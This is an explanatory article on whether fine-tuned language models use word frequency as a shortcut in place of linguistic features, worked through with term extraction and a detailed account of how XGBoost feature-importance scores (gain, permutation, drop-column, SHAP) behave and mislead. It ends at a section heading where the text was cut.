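# Do fine-tuned language models rely on word frequency instead of linguistic features? What feature-importance scores and other tests show

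## Word frequency, linguistic features and the three claims to keep apart

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first at length on general text, then briefly on labelled examples of a single task, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. These models often classify new examples well, but their accuracy doesn't show what they learned from the labelled examples. One of the easiest things to learn is how common the words are. Word frequency correlates with many of the properties linguists study, so a classifier can get many examples right by tracking frequency without learning the property its labels stand for.

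Automatic terminology extraction is the task of marking specialist terms in a text. *Tachycardia*, an abnormally fast heartbeat, is a medical term that is rare in general English, while *heart* is a medical term that is common. A model that has learned to treat rare words as terms marks *tachycardia* and misses *heart*. Both words are examples in the guidelines for ACTER, a collection of texts on corruption, dressage, heart failure and wind energy with hand-marked terms. Marciniak, Rychlik and Mykowiecka (2025) explain in *Do transformer-based token classification methods solve the problem of terminology extraction?* that the guidelines class *tachycardia* as a term only experts fully understand and *heart* as one any educated reader knows. The guidelines also have a category for words like *p-value*, which appears in cardiology papers and is unfamiliar to most outsiders but belongs to statistics.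 A model that relies on rarity would tend to mark *p-value* too, although a cardiology glossary would leave it out. The models that Marciniak and colleagues fine-tuned on these texts did favour rare words and had trouble with frequent ones.

### Surface features and linguistic features

Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which a network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary, unlabelled text. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely studied models, learned by filling in hidden words; RoBERTa's pretraining text contained about 30 billion words. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on labelled examples of one task, making small changes to its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels do not identify the property the annotators had in mind, so if two properties fit them equally well, the network may learn either.

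Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, distinguish between surface features and linguistic features. A surface feature is one that a simple program could detect without analysing grammar or meaning, such as whether a sentence has more than a certain number of words, contains *the* or is in title case. Word frequency and the number of words that two sentences share are also surface features. A linguistic feature, such as part of speech, syntactic role or entailment between words, depends on grammatical structure or meaning. One of their linguistic features is whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. Each sentence contains exactly one *-ing* word, so a reader has to know which verb is the main one to tell them apart.

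Whether a word is a term is a linguistic property, because it depends on what the word means in context. Marciniak and colleagues give the example of *bubble*, which is an economic term in a sentence about the housing market but not a term in a sentence about a tyre. Its frequency in general English is the same in both sentences, so no rule based on that frequency alone can get both right. Linguistic features can also be unreliable cues. Most terms in ACTER are single nouns, adjective–noun pairs or noun–noun pairs, but so are many phrases that are not terms.

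### Four quantities called frequency

Studies of this problem use the word "frequency" for several measurements that can point in opposite directions.

Corpus frequency is how often a word occurs in a large general collection of text. Researchers often give it on the Zipf scale, which is the base-ten logarithm of the word's count per billion words, so one point is a tenfold difference. A word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf value of 3, and one that occurs a hundred times per million has a value of 5. *Search/Filter words*, the search page of the British English database SUBTLEX-UK, labels values from 1 to 3 as low frequency and values from 4 to 7 as high. Marciniak and colleagues took their counts from a trillion words of web text. In that text, *the* occurs about 23 billion times, a Zipf value of roughly 7.4, and the rarest listed words occur a little over 12,700 times, a value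 of roughly 1.1.

Term frequency is how often a word or phrase occurs in the document or domain collection under analysis. *Corruption* occurs 300 times in ACTER's corruption texts, so its term frequency there is 300, however common it is in general English. Older extraction methods often compared a word's term frequency with its frequency in general English, on the reasoning that a word much more common in wind-energy texts than elsewhere is probably a wind-energy term.

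Document frequency is the number of documents that contain the word at least once. It matters mainly because it is used to calculate TF-IDF, a weight that is higher for words concentrated in few documents. In its basic form, the weight is the term frequency multiplied by log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of documents and *d* is the document frequency. *Textual Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Sun and Taylor, 2026), counts two words in three short quotations. *Darkness* occurs two, one and three times, and *hate* occurs one, zero and three times. Both words occur three times in the last quotation, but their weights there differ. *Darkness* is in all three quotations, so its weight is 3 × log(3/3), which is zero. *Hate* is in two of the three, so its weight is 3 × log(3/2), about 1.2 with natural logarithms.

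Word–label association is how much more often a word occurs with one label than with the others in the training data. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(label | word)/p(label). Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, prefer a test statistic that also takes account of how often the word occurs:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

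Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, and $n$ is the number of occurrences. In a dataset with three equally common labels, $p_0$ is 1/3. A word with 40 of its 60 occurrences under one label then has a mutual information of 0.69 and a *z* of 5.5. A word with two of its three occurrences under that label has the same mutual information but a *z* of 1.2. A very common word with 2,300 of its 6,000 occurrences under that label has a mutual information of 0.14 and a *z* of 8.2. So *z* partly reflects how often a word occurs in the training data. In SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found that the words with the highest *z* for the label "neutral" were *for* and *to*.

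A term-marking model that reads one sentence at a time cannot count a word over the whole collection, so it cannot compute term frequency or TF-IDF. It could, however, have learned corpus frequency in pretraining and word–label associations in fine-tuning. A model that relies on corpus frequency will mark rare words that never appeared in its labelled examples, while one that relies on associations will mark words that were terms in its training texts, even where they are no longer terms. Marciniak and colleagues report signs of both.

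### When a useful cue becomes a shortcut

The present use of the word "shortcut" goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when the conditions change. Their example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. Shape is the intended rule because people expect the network to use it, but the other rules fit the training pictures equally well.

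Rarity is a better justified clue to terms than position is to stars, because there is a reason for the correlation. Few people need a word for an abnormally fast heartbeat, which explains both why the word is rare and why it is a specialist term. Many correlations have natural causes like this. Photographs of cows mostly show grass because cows graze. Words with general meanings tend to be more frequent than words with specific ones, so frequency can serve as a proxy for entailment. Relying on such a cue becomes a fault when the cue doesn't match the intended property, as with a cow on a beach or a text full of everyday words that happen to be terms.

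Researchers disagree about how suspicious to be of these correlations. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that in complex language understanding no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always overturn it. *Amazing* is associated with positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also be negated or used sarcastically. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost any realistic dataset will contain correlations between single words and labels, including many that nobody would call a bias. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both *pizza* and *amazing* will predict a positive review. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a community in which *amazing* is an insult. Eisenstein argues that dataset statistics cannot distinguish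 the two cases, and that doing so requires knowledge of the language and the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make that judgement more exact by asking whether changing a feature would change the label and whether adding the feature would be enough to produce the label. A director's name in a film review meets neither condition, so it is irrelevant. The word *not* meets only the first, because a reader needs both the word and the rest of the sentence to determine the label. A model should therefore use such a feature, but it makes an error if it ignores the other relevant information.

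Corpus frequency looks more like the director's name. If a news story made *tachycardia* a common word, its frequency would jump, but it would still be a medical term. This experiment is hard to run because in practice nobody can change a word's frequency and keep everything else about the word the same. Another reason for caution is Eisenstein's argument that word frequencies tend to change from one domain to another, while basic facts about the language do not. The link between rarity and being a term depends on word frequencies, so although it is strong in texts on heart failure, there is no reason to expect it to be as strong in texts on corruption.

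### Three claims about a cue

"The model relies on word frequency" can mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

- The cue predicts the label in the data. Counts, association statistics and the feature-importance scores of simple classifiers trained on the same dataset bear on this claim, and none of them involves the neural network at all.
- The network encodes the cue, meaning that its internal vectors contain the information. The usual evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to read a property out of those vectors.
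- The network uses the cue, meaning that its output depends on it. The best evidence comes from changing the cue in the text or inside the network and watching the prediction, or from testing on data where cue and label disagree; attention weights and attribution scores, which estimate how much each input word contributed, bear on it less directly.

A cue can predict the label without the network using it. In MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when *never* is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that this figure alone does not show that a BERT model trained on the data relies on the word. They removed surface patterns from the sentences without changing the correct label, and checked whether the predictions changed. By that test, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, and RoBERTa, trained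 on the same dataset, relied on six.

A network can also encode a feature without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' vectors with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors. A fine-tuned network could easily retain information about word frequency from pretraining in the same way, even if it had no bearing on the task.

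Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, a more recent language model, on true-or-false questions. They ranked the model's internal features by how closely they lined up with a probe for truth, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only the probe picked out flipped 6%. This is one probe on one model, but the result is a reason to hesitate before concluding that a model uses information just because a probe can detect it.

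A model can use word frequency only if its vectors encode it. But frequency does not have to predict the label in the fine-tuning data for the model to use it, because a preference for rare words could in principle survive from pretraining.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot separate them

The standard way to check a classifier is to train it on a random part of the labelled data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This reveals whether a model has memorised its examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because the random split gives both parts the same correlations.

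Suppose a dataset has 1,000 candidate words, half of them terms, and that 450 of the 500 terms are rare while 450 of the 500 other words are common. The rule "rare means term" labels 900 of these words correctly, and these are called frequency-consistent examples. The 100 it labels incorrectly are frequency-adversarial examples. A random test set of 200 words will contain about 180 frequency-consistent examples and 20 frequency-adversarial ones, so the rule scores about 90% on it, as it does on the training data. A network that also scores 90% may be applying that rule, or it may equally have learned a good deal about terms and make its mistakes on other words. In a new domain where only 150 of the 500 terms are rare, the rule would score 60% and find only 30% of the terms, but the original test set would not reveal this.

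A test score of 97% would be more informative, since frequency alone cannot produce it in this example. The network would have to use something else as well, though it might still rely on frequency when other evidence is weak. Scoring the frequency-adversarial examples separately helps more, provided someone has thought of the cue beforehand and the test set contains enough of these examples (twenty is a small sample).

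Collecting more data in the same way does not help either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased collector, who starts with a balanced supply of reviews and discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain *amazing*. A remaining review with *amazing* is then positive with probability 1/(2 − *r*). If the collector discards half, that probability is two thirds, however many reviews are collected. Any test set drawn from the same reviews has the same bias.

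In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's reliance on a shortcut can be hidden by a test set that contains the same shortcut as the training data. They inserted the word *honestly* into short texts labelled with one of four emotional states: never for "neutral", in a third of the texts for "amusement", in two thirds for "joy" and always for "excitement". BERT, fine-tuned on these texts, reached an accuracy of 0.914 on a test set with the same pattern but only 0.203 when the pattern was reversed. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with a similar insertion scheme across five star ratings, accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.364. The inserted word is a much cruder cue than natural word frequency and works through word–label association, so the size of these drops does not carry over to rare terms.

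## How feature-importance scores are computed in gradient-boosted trees

An analyst can test whether word frequency predicts the labels in a dataset by training a classifier that is more transparent than a neural network. The analyst records a few properties of each word or phrase in columns, such as its Zipf value and part of speech, trains decision trees on those columns and computes a feature-importance score for each one. The score measures how much the trees' fit or output depends on that column. At least five scores are in common use, and they can rank the same columns differently. Some also have biases that tend to favour frequency columns.

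A small invented dataset is enough to show how the scores work. It has 100 candidate phrases, 50 of which are terms. Each phrase has two yes/no features: whether it is rare in general English, and whether it matches a noun-phrase pattern (a single noun, an adjective and a noun, or two nouns). Among the terms, 40 are rare and 35 match the pattern. Among the other phrases, 10 are rare and 15 match. The two features are independent within each class, which gives these counts:

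| | Terms | Other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, matches the pattern | 28 | 3 |
| Rare, does not match | 12 | 7 |
| Common, matches the pattern | 7 | 12 |
| Common, does not match | 3 | 28 |

### Boosting, one tree at a time

A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes/no tests, and assigns a number to each leaf. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) is a widely used implementation. Of 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it.

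For a task with two labels, the leaf numbers add up to a score in log-odds. A score of zero means a probability of 0.5 that the phrase is a term, and a positive score means a higher probability. Training goes as follows:

1. XGBoost starts every phrase at the same score. Here that score is zero, so each phrase has a probability *p* of 0.5.
2. It computes two numbers for each phrase from the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The slope, *g* = *p* − *y*, shows which way the score should move (*y* is 1 for a term and 0 otherwise). The curvature, *h* = *p*(1 − *p*), shows how quickly the slope changes. At the start, *g* is −0.5 for every term and 0.5 for every other phrase, and *h* is 0.25 for all of them.
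3. It tries every possible split on every feature and makes the one that reduces the loss most. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way, until it reaches a depth limit or no split is worth making.
4. It adds each leaf's number to the scores of the phrases in that leaf, usually after multiplying it by a learning rate such as 0.1, so that each tree makes only a small correction.
5. It recomputes *g* and *h* from the new scores and builds the next tree.

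The third step needs a measure of how good a split is. Let *G* be the sum of *g* over the phrases in a group, and *H* the sum of *h*. Adding a number *w* to all their scores changes the loss by about *Gw* + ½*Hw*². XGBoost adds a penalty of ½λ*w*² to discourage large corrections. The best choice of *w* is then −*G*/(*H* + λ), which lowers the penalised loss by ½*G*²/(*H* + λ). The gain of a split is the reduction from treating the two groups separately, minus the reduction from keeping them together:

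$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{\lambda+H_L}+\frac{G_R^2}{\lambda+H_R}-\frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{\lambda+H_L+H_R}\right]-\gamma$$

The subscripts *L* and *R* stand for the left and right groups. γ is a fixed penalty for each extra leaf, so a split has to reduce the loss by more than γ to be worth making.

In the example, λ and γ are both zero. A split on rarity puts 40 terms and 10 other phrases in the rare group, so *G* there is 40 × (−0.5) + 10 × 0.5 = −15, and *H* is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. The common group has a *G* of 15 and the same *H*. The two *G* values add to zero, so the third fraction is zero and the gain is ½(225/12.5 + 225/12.5) = 18. A split on the pattern gives *G* values of −10 and 10, and the gain is ½(100/12.5 + 100/12.5) = 8. XGBoost therefore splits on rarity first.

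For simplicity, suppose that each tree makes only one split and that the learning rate is 1. The first tree gives rare phrases a score of 1.2 and common ones −1.2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. A second split on rarity would gain only 0.3, while a split on the pattern would gain 5.2, so the second tree uses the pattern. It adds 0.76 to the scores of matching phrases and subtracts 0.76 from the others. The pattern's gain is below its original 8 because rare phrases match the pattern more often than common ones do (31 of 50, against 19 of 50), so the first tree has already captured part of what the pattern predicts.

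The average log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50 with the first tree and to 0.45 with the second. Accuracy rises from 50% to 80% with the first tree and doesn't change with the second, because the pattern changes the probabilities without moving any phrase across 0.5. A word like *heart*, which is common but matches the pattern, gets a final probability of 0.39, so the model still misclassifies it.

Real frequency columns also have missing values, because word lists leave out the rarest words. At each split, XGBoost tries sending the examples with missing values to one side and then to the other, and keeps the better choice. The model can therefore use a missing frequency as a sign that a word is rare.

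### Five scores for the same two features

Gain importance is the total gain from all splits on a feature. In the two-tree model, it is 18 for rarity and 5.2 for the pattern. Some software reports the average gain per split instead, which was the default in XGBoost when Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) used it in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*. The choice matters for a feature like a Zipf value, which may have one very useful split and dozens of minor ones. Its total gain would be high and its average gain much lower.

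Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature, here one for each feature. It doesn't measure how useful the splits are. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trained XGBoost to predict the sentiment of airline tweets from 1,686 word columns. The top word was *thank* by gain and permutation importance, but *to* by split count. Trees have many opportunities to make small splits on a very common word, even if it has little to do with the task.

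Permutation importance is how much accuracy falls when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the phrases without retraining the model. Shuffling rarity lowers accuracy by 30 points on average, to 50%. Shuffling the pattern doesn't change accuracy, because no prediction crosses 0.5, but it does raise log loss by 0.10, compared with 0.31 for rarity. A score of zero may therefore only mean that the performance measure is too coarse to detect the feature's effect.

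Drop-column importance is the accuracy lost when the analyst removes a column and trains a new model. Without rarity, the trees can still use the pattern, and accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, so rarity scores 10 points. Without the pattern, accuracy stays at 80%, so the pattern again scores zero.

Shapley importance comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Features are the players, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is whatever the analyst wants to explain, computed with only the features in the set *S*. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join:

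$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the full set of *M* features, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. With accuracy as the payoff, rarity and the pattern can be added in two orders. If rarity is added first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and the pattern adds nothing. If the pattern is added first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 70% and rarity adds another 10 points. Rarity's share is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points, and the pattern's is (0 + 20)/2 = 10. The shares add up to the total improvement of 30 points.

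| Score | Rarity | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the first split | 18 | 8 |
| Total gain, two trees | 18 | 5.2 |
| Split count | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation, accuracy points | 30 | 0 |
| Drop-column, accuracy points | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley share of accuracy, points | 20 | 10 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. This particular model loses 30 points of accuracy when its rarity column becomes useless, whereas any model would lose 10 points if nobody had recorded rarity. The 10-point figure is more relevant to whether the task needs frequency at all. The pattern reaches 70% by itself, but its drop-column score is zero because it adds no accuracy once rarity is available.

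SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the same averaging to individual predictions, with the payoff defined as the model's expected output when only some of the phrase's features are known. For *heart*, rarity contributes −1.2 and the pattern 0.76, which add up to the score of −0.44. For *tachycardia*, which is rare and matches the pattern, the contributions are 1.2 and 0.76. Averaging the absolute values over all 100 phrases gives a global importance of 1.2 for rarity and 0.76 for the pattern. These averages measure influence on the output without using the labels, so a feature that pushes many predictions the wrong way can still have a high SHAP importance.

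The direct computation is slow because *M* features have 2^*M* subsets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, uses the structure of the trees to speed it up. When a split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the phrase would take; otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. It handles all the subsets in a single pass by tracking the proportion of them that reaches each leaf. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, it can explain a prediction in 0.08 seconds.

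### When two columns carry the same information

A study of terms might well include several frequency columns, such as Zipf values from subtitles and counts from web text and newspapers. Suppose we add a third column to the example that exactly copies the rarity column. The phrases, labels and best possible accuracy stay the same, but most of the scores change.

- The gain of 18 goes to whichever copy XGBoost happens to choose, or the two copies share it if different trees use different ones.
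- The drop-column score falls to zero for both copies, because each can replace the other. All three features now score zero in a model that is 80% accurate.
- Permutation importance depends on how the trees use the copies. If they use only one, it scores 30 and the other scores zero. If each copy has half the weight, shuffling one makes the two disagree on about half the phrases, and the pattern then decides those. Accuracy falls only to 75%, so each copy scores 5 points.
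- The Shapley share of each copy is 11.7 points, and the pattern's share falls from 10 to 6.7. The pattern contributes its 20 points only when it joins before both copies, which now happens in a third of the orders instead of half.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the general formula for the Shapley case. It points out that a model with a redundant column and an equivalent model without it can give the same output for every realistic input and still have different Shapley values. The result therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a separate feature. With ten copies of the rarity column, the pattern's share in the example would fall to 1.8 points. TreeSHAP behaves differently because it takes its information only from the trees. If all the trees split on one copy, the other gets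 a value of zero, although it contains the same information.

Frequency columns from real corpora are similar but not identical. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when features are correlated, the one that boosting chooses first tends to keep its lead. The first tree removes part of the signal that the features share, and the feature it used then predicts the remaining errors slightly better than the others do. This small advantage builds up over thousands of trees. They tested this on five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. In a single boosted model, importance became steadily more concentrated on one feature as the number of trees grew. This did not happen when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

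Using a larger model therefore does not fix unstable rankings. In simulations with correlations of 0.9, a single model of about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible SHAP rankings of any method that Caraker and colleagues tried, with a stability of 0.938, where 1 means identical rankings on every run. Averaging over separately trained models raised this to about 0.977. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging raised stability to 0.925, from 0.376 for the usual method of explaining the single best model. Their full procedure trains 200 XGBoost models on random subsets of the columns, discards the inaccurate ones, picks up to 30 that rely on different features and averages their SHAP values. Retraining with different random seeds and averaging the results worked equally well in the simulations and nearly as well on the cancer data.

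Averaging makes a ranking reproducible, but it can't establish which of two nearly identical features matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes between them. A faithful ranking can stay stable only if it leaves the pair unranked.

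Leaving the frequency columns unranked does little harm when comparing frequency with grammar, because it hardly matters which corpus the counts came from. The analyst can treat all the frequency columns as one feature by shuffling them together, dropping them together or entering them as a single player in the Shapley calculation. In the example, this restores the original scores of 30, 10 and 20 points. Adding up the two copies' separate scores gives the right total only for gain. The sums for the other measures are 10 points for permutation (if the copies have equal weight), zero for drop-column and 23.3 for Shapley.

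Fields define the importance of a group in different ways (*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, 2025), so grouping features still requires choosing a definition. Grouping also can't correct every effect of correlation, since a linguistic column may itself correlate with frequency. In a simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), where some features had stronger correlations than others, features with no effect on the outcome received the highest impurity-based importance, a measure closely related to gain.

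### Columns with many distinct values

The example uses a yes/no feature for rarity, but a real Zipf column can have a different value for every phrase. With 100 phrases, it has up to 99 possible splits, while the pattern has one. XGBoost picks the best available split, so a column with more options has more chances to look useful by luck. A tree can also split on a Zipf column repeatedly along the same path, but on a yes/no feature only once. Frequency measures usually have many values and grammatical ones often have few, so this bias makes frequency look more important than it is.

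In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues demonstrated the effect in random forests, which average many independently trained trees instead of boosting them. They generated 120 examples with random labels and five features unrelated to the labels. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance, the random-forest counterpart of gain, strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. The number of possible splits grows quickly with the number of unordered categories, from one split for two categories to seven for four.

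They then made the two-category feature informative, with a positive-label probability of 0.3 for one category and 0.7 for the other. Gini importance still failed to identify it. Permutation importance did better because its average for useless features is close to zero, although its scores varied more for features with many categories. It ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs, but when the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, it did so in only 19%, no better than picking one of the five features at random.

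Strobl and colleagues propose choosing the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for how many categories each feature has, and training each tree on a sample drawn without replacement. With this method, the informative feature ranked first in 99% of runs in the easier case and 37% in the harder one. For ordinary random forests, *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a correction to Gini importance that removes the bias and takes almost no extra time.

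Boosted trees have the same problem. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) illustrates it with an ID column that has a different value for each example. Such a column can fit the training labels better than any real feature but is useless for new examples. A column containing the phrase itself would behave similarly. One solution is to choose splits on some examples and measure their gain on others, where a split that fits only by chance brings no gain on average. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) introduces such a measure, which gives a useless feature an expected score of zero. In tests on 60 datasets, it selected features better on average than ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP.

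Analysts can also run a quick check that works with any score. They add a shuffled copy of the Zipf column to the data and retrain the model. The copy has as many distinct values as the original but no connection to the labels, so its score shows how much importance such a column can get by chance.

### The same predictions with different gains

Gain also depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the first tree in the example can make two levels of splits instead of one. If it splits on rarity and then splits both groups on the pattern, rarity has a gain of 18 and the pattern has 3.5. If random column sampling excludes rarity from the first split, the tree splits on the pattern first and then on rarity. The pattern then has a gain of 8 and rarity has 13.5. Both trees sort the phrases into the same four leaves, so they make identical predictions.

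A feature's gain can even fall when the model relies on it more. Lundberg and colleagues call this inconsistency and show it with two small models of disease risk. In the first, the risk is 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and zero for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first. If the four combinations are equally common, the gain, measured as the reduction in average squared error, is 400 for fever and 800 for cough. In the second model, a cough adds another 10 points of risk, and the tree splits on cough first. Cough is now more important, but its gain drops to 625, while fever's rises to 800. When two features matter mainly in combination, the lower split gets most of the gain, so moving cough to the top reduces its gain by more than the extra 10 points increase it.

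SHAP values do not have this problem. For a patient with both symptoms, they are 30 for each feature in the first model, and 30 for fever and 35 for cough in the second. SHAP is consistent, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, the feature's score cannot go down. Lundberg and colleagues show that SHAP is the only method of its type that is consistent, gives no credit to missing features and produces scores that add up to the output. They also asked 34 people to divide the 60 points by which the first patient's risk exceeded the average, and the most popular answer was an equal split.

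These guarantees are limited. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. Here, a feature is irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal sets of feature values that are enough to fix the prediction. Kumar and colleagues object that when a model multiplies together independent features centred on zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, even when one has a much larger value than the others. They conclude that Shapley values can prompt an investigation into whether a model uses a spurious correlation, but don't directly show whether it does.

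### Impossible phrases

Permutation importance avoids the dependence on split order, but shuffling can create unrealistic combinations of values. If the analyst shuffles the Zipf values but not the web counts, some rows describe phrases that are very rare in one corpus and very common in the other. No such phrase exists, so the trees have never been trained on one. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

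They tested how much this matters by simulating data with ten features whose true effects they knew. Five features had the same effect on the outcome, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. In a linear model, all five correctly had the same rank. Flexible models predict poorly where they have no training data, and shuffling correlated columns forces them to make many such predictions.

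A smaller simulation shows how an irrelevant feature can appear important. The outcome depended on only one of two strongly correlated features. The forest learned this where there were plenty of training examples. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, some of its trees relied on the wrong feature because there were no training examples to correct the error. Shuffling moved many examples into those regions, so the predictions changed and the irrelevant feature received a positive score.

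One remedy is to shuffle a column only among examples that are similar in the other columns, as *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes. Another is to train a new model after shuffling or removing the column, so that the model never predicts for impossible inputs. In bicycle-rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but near the bottom when they retrained the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three more methods that reduce or remove the problem. One of them replaces a column with artificial values that preserve its relationship to the others.

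Like drop-column importance, these methods give low scores to features that other features can replace. A Zipf column would score close to zero if the data also contained web counts, so the analyst still has to group the frequency columns first. Some researchers do not regard the higher scores from ordinary shuffling as an error. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that they appear only when the features really are associated with the outcome, and that they can be useful in genetics, where a cluster of correlated markers helps to locate the relevant gene. High scores for all the frequency columns are also not much of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether any frequency information predicts the labels, but they are a problem when the analyst compares them with the score of a grammatical feature that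 has no near-copies.

SHAP can have the same problem with impossible inputs. Some versions fill in unknown features with values from other examples, ignoring the known ones. Kumar and colleagues describe a model in which one column is the product of two others, so replacing any one of the three breaks the relationship. TF-IDF is such a column because it is term frequency multiplied by a factor based on document frequency. Other versions of SHAP use only realistic combinations, but they need a model of how the features depend on one another, and they can assign importance to a feature that the classifier never uses. Kumar and colleagues consider neither option satisfactory. Treating TF-IDF, term frequency and document frequency as a single group avoids the choice for those three columns.

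### Scoring on a new domain

Even after all of these corrections, frequency can have a high score that holds only for the domain of the training data. Suppose the two-tree model moves to a new domain where 15 of the 50 terms are rare instead of 40, with nothing else changed. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 55%. Shuffling the rarity column in the new domain lowers accuracy by 5 points instead of 30, while a rule based only on the pattern would still be 70% accurate. Total gain and split count would not show these changes, because XGBoost computes them during training and they stay the same wherever the model is used.

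If a dataset covers several domains, as ACTER does, the analyst can train on all but one domain, compute permutation importance on the held-out domain, and repeat this for each domain. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, testing a random forest on types of fact absent from its training data. They also merged two strongly correlated features into one before shuffling.

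SHAP can be adapted for the same purpose by using the model's loss as the payoff instead of its output. A feature's SHAP value then shows whether it makes the predictions better or worse. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of hospital data to predict how long medical procedures would take, then followed it over the next three years. A feature recording atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased it, because technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took. In another test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the SHAP values for one of the rooms changed abruptly at that point. The same method could show whether a term's rarity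 still helps the model in a new domain or has started to cause errors, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

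## What feature-based classifiers reveal about data and networks

Researchers have applied transparent classifiers to several real tasks where word frequency is an obvious cue. Frequency helps in most of them, but often through another feature, such as a ratio of two frequencies or a vector from a pretrained model.

### Term extraction with decision trees

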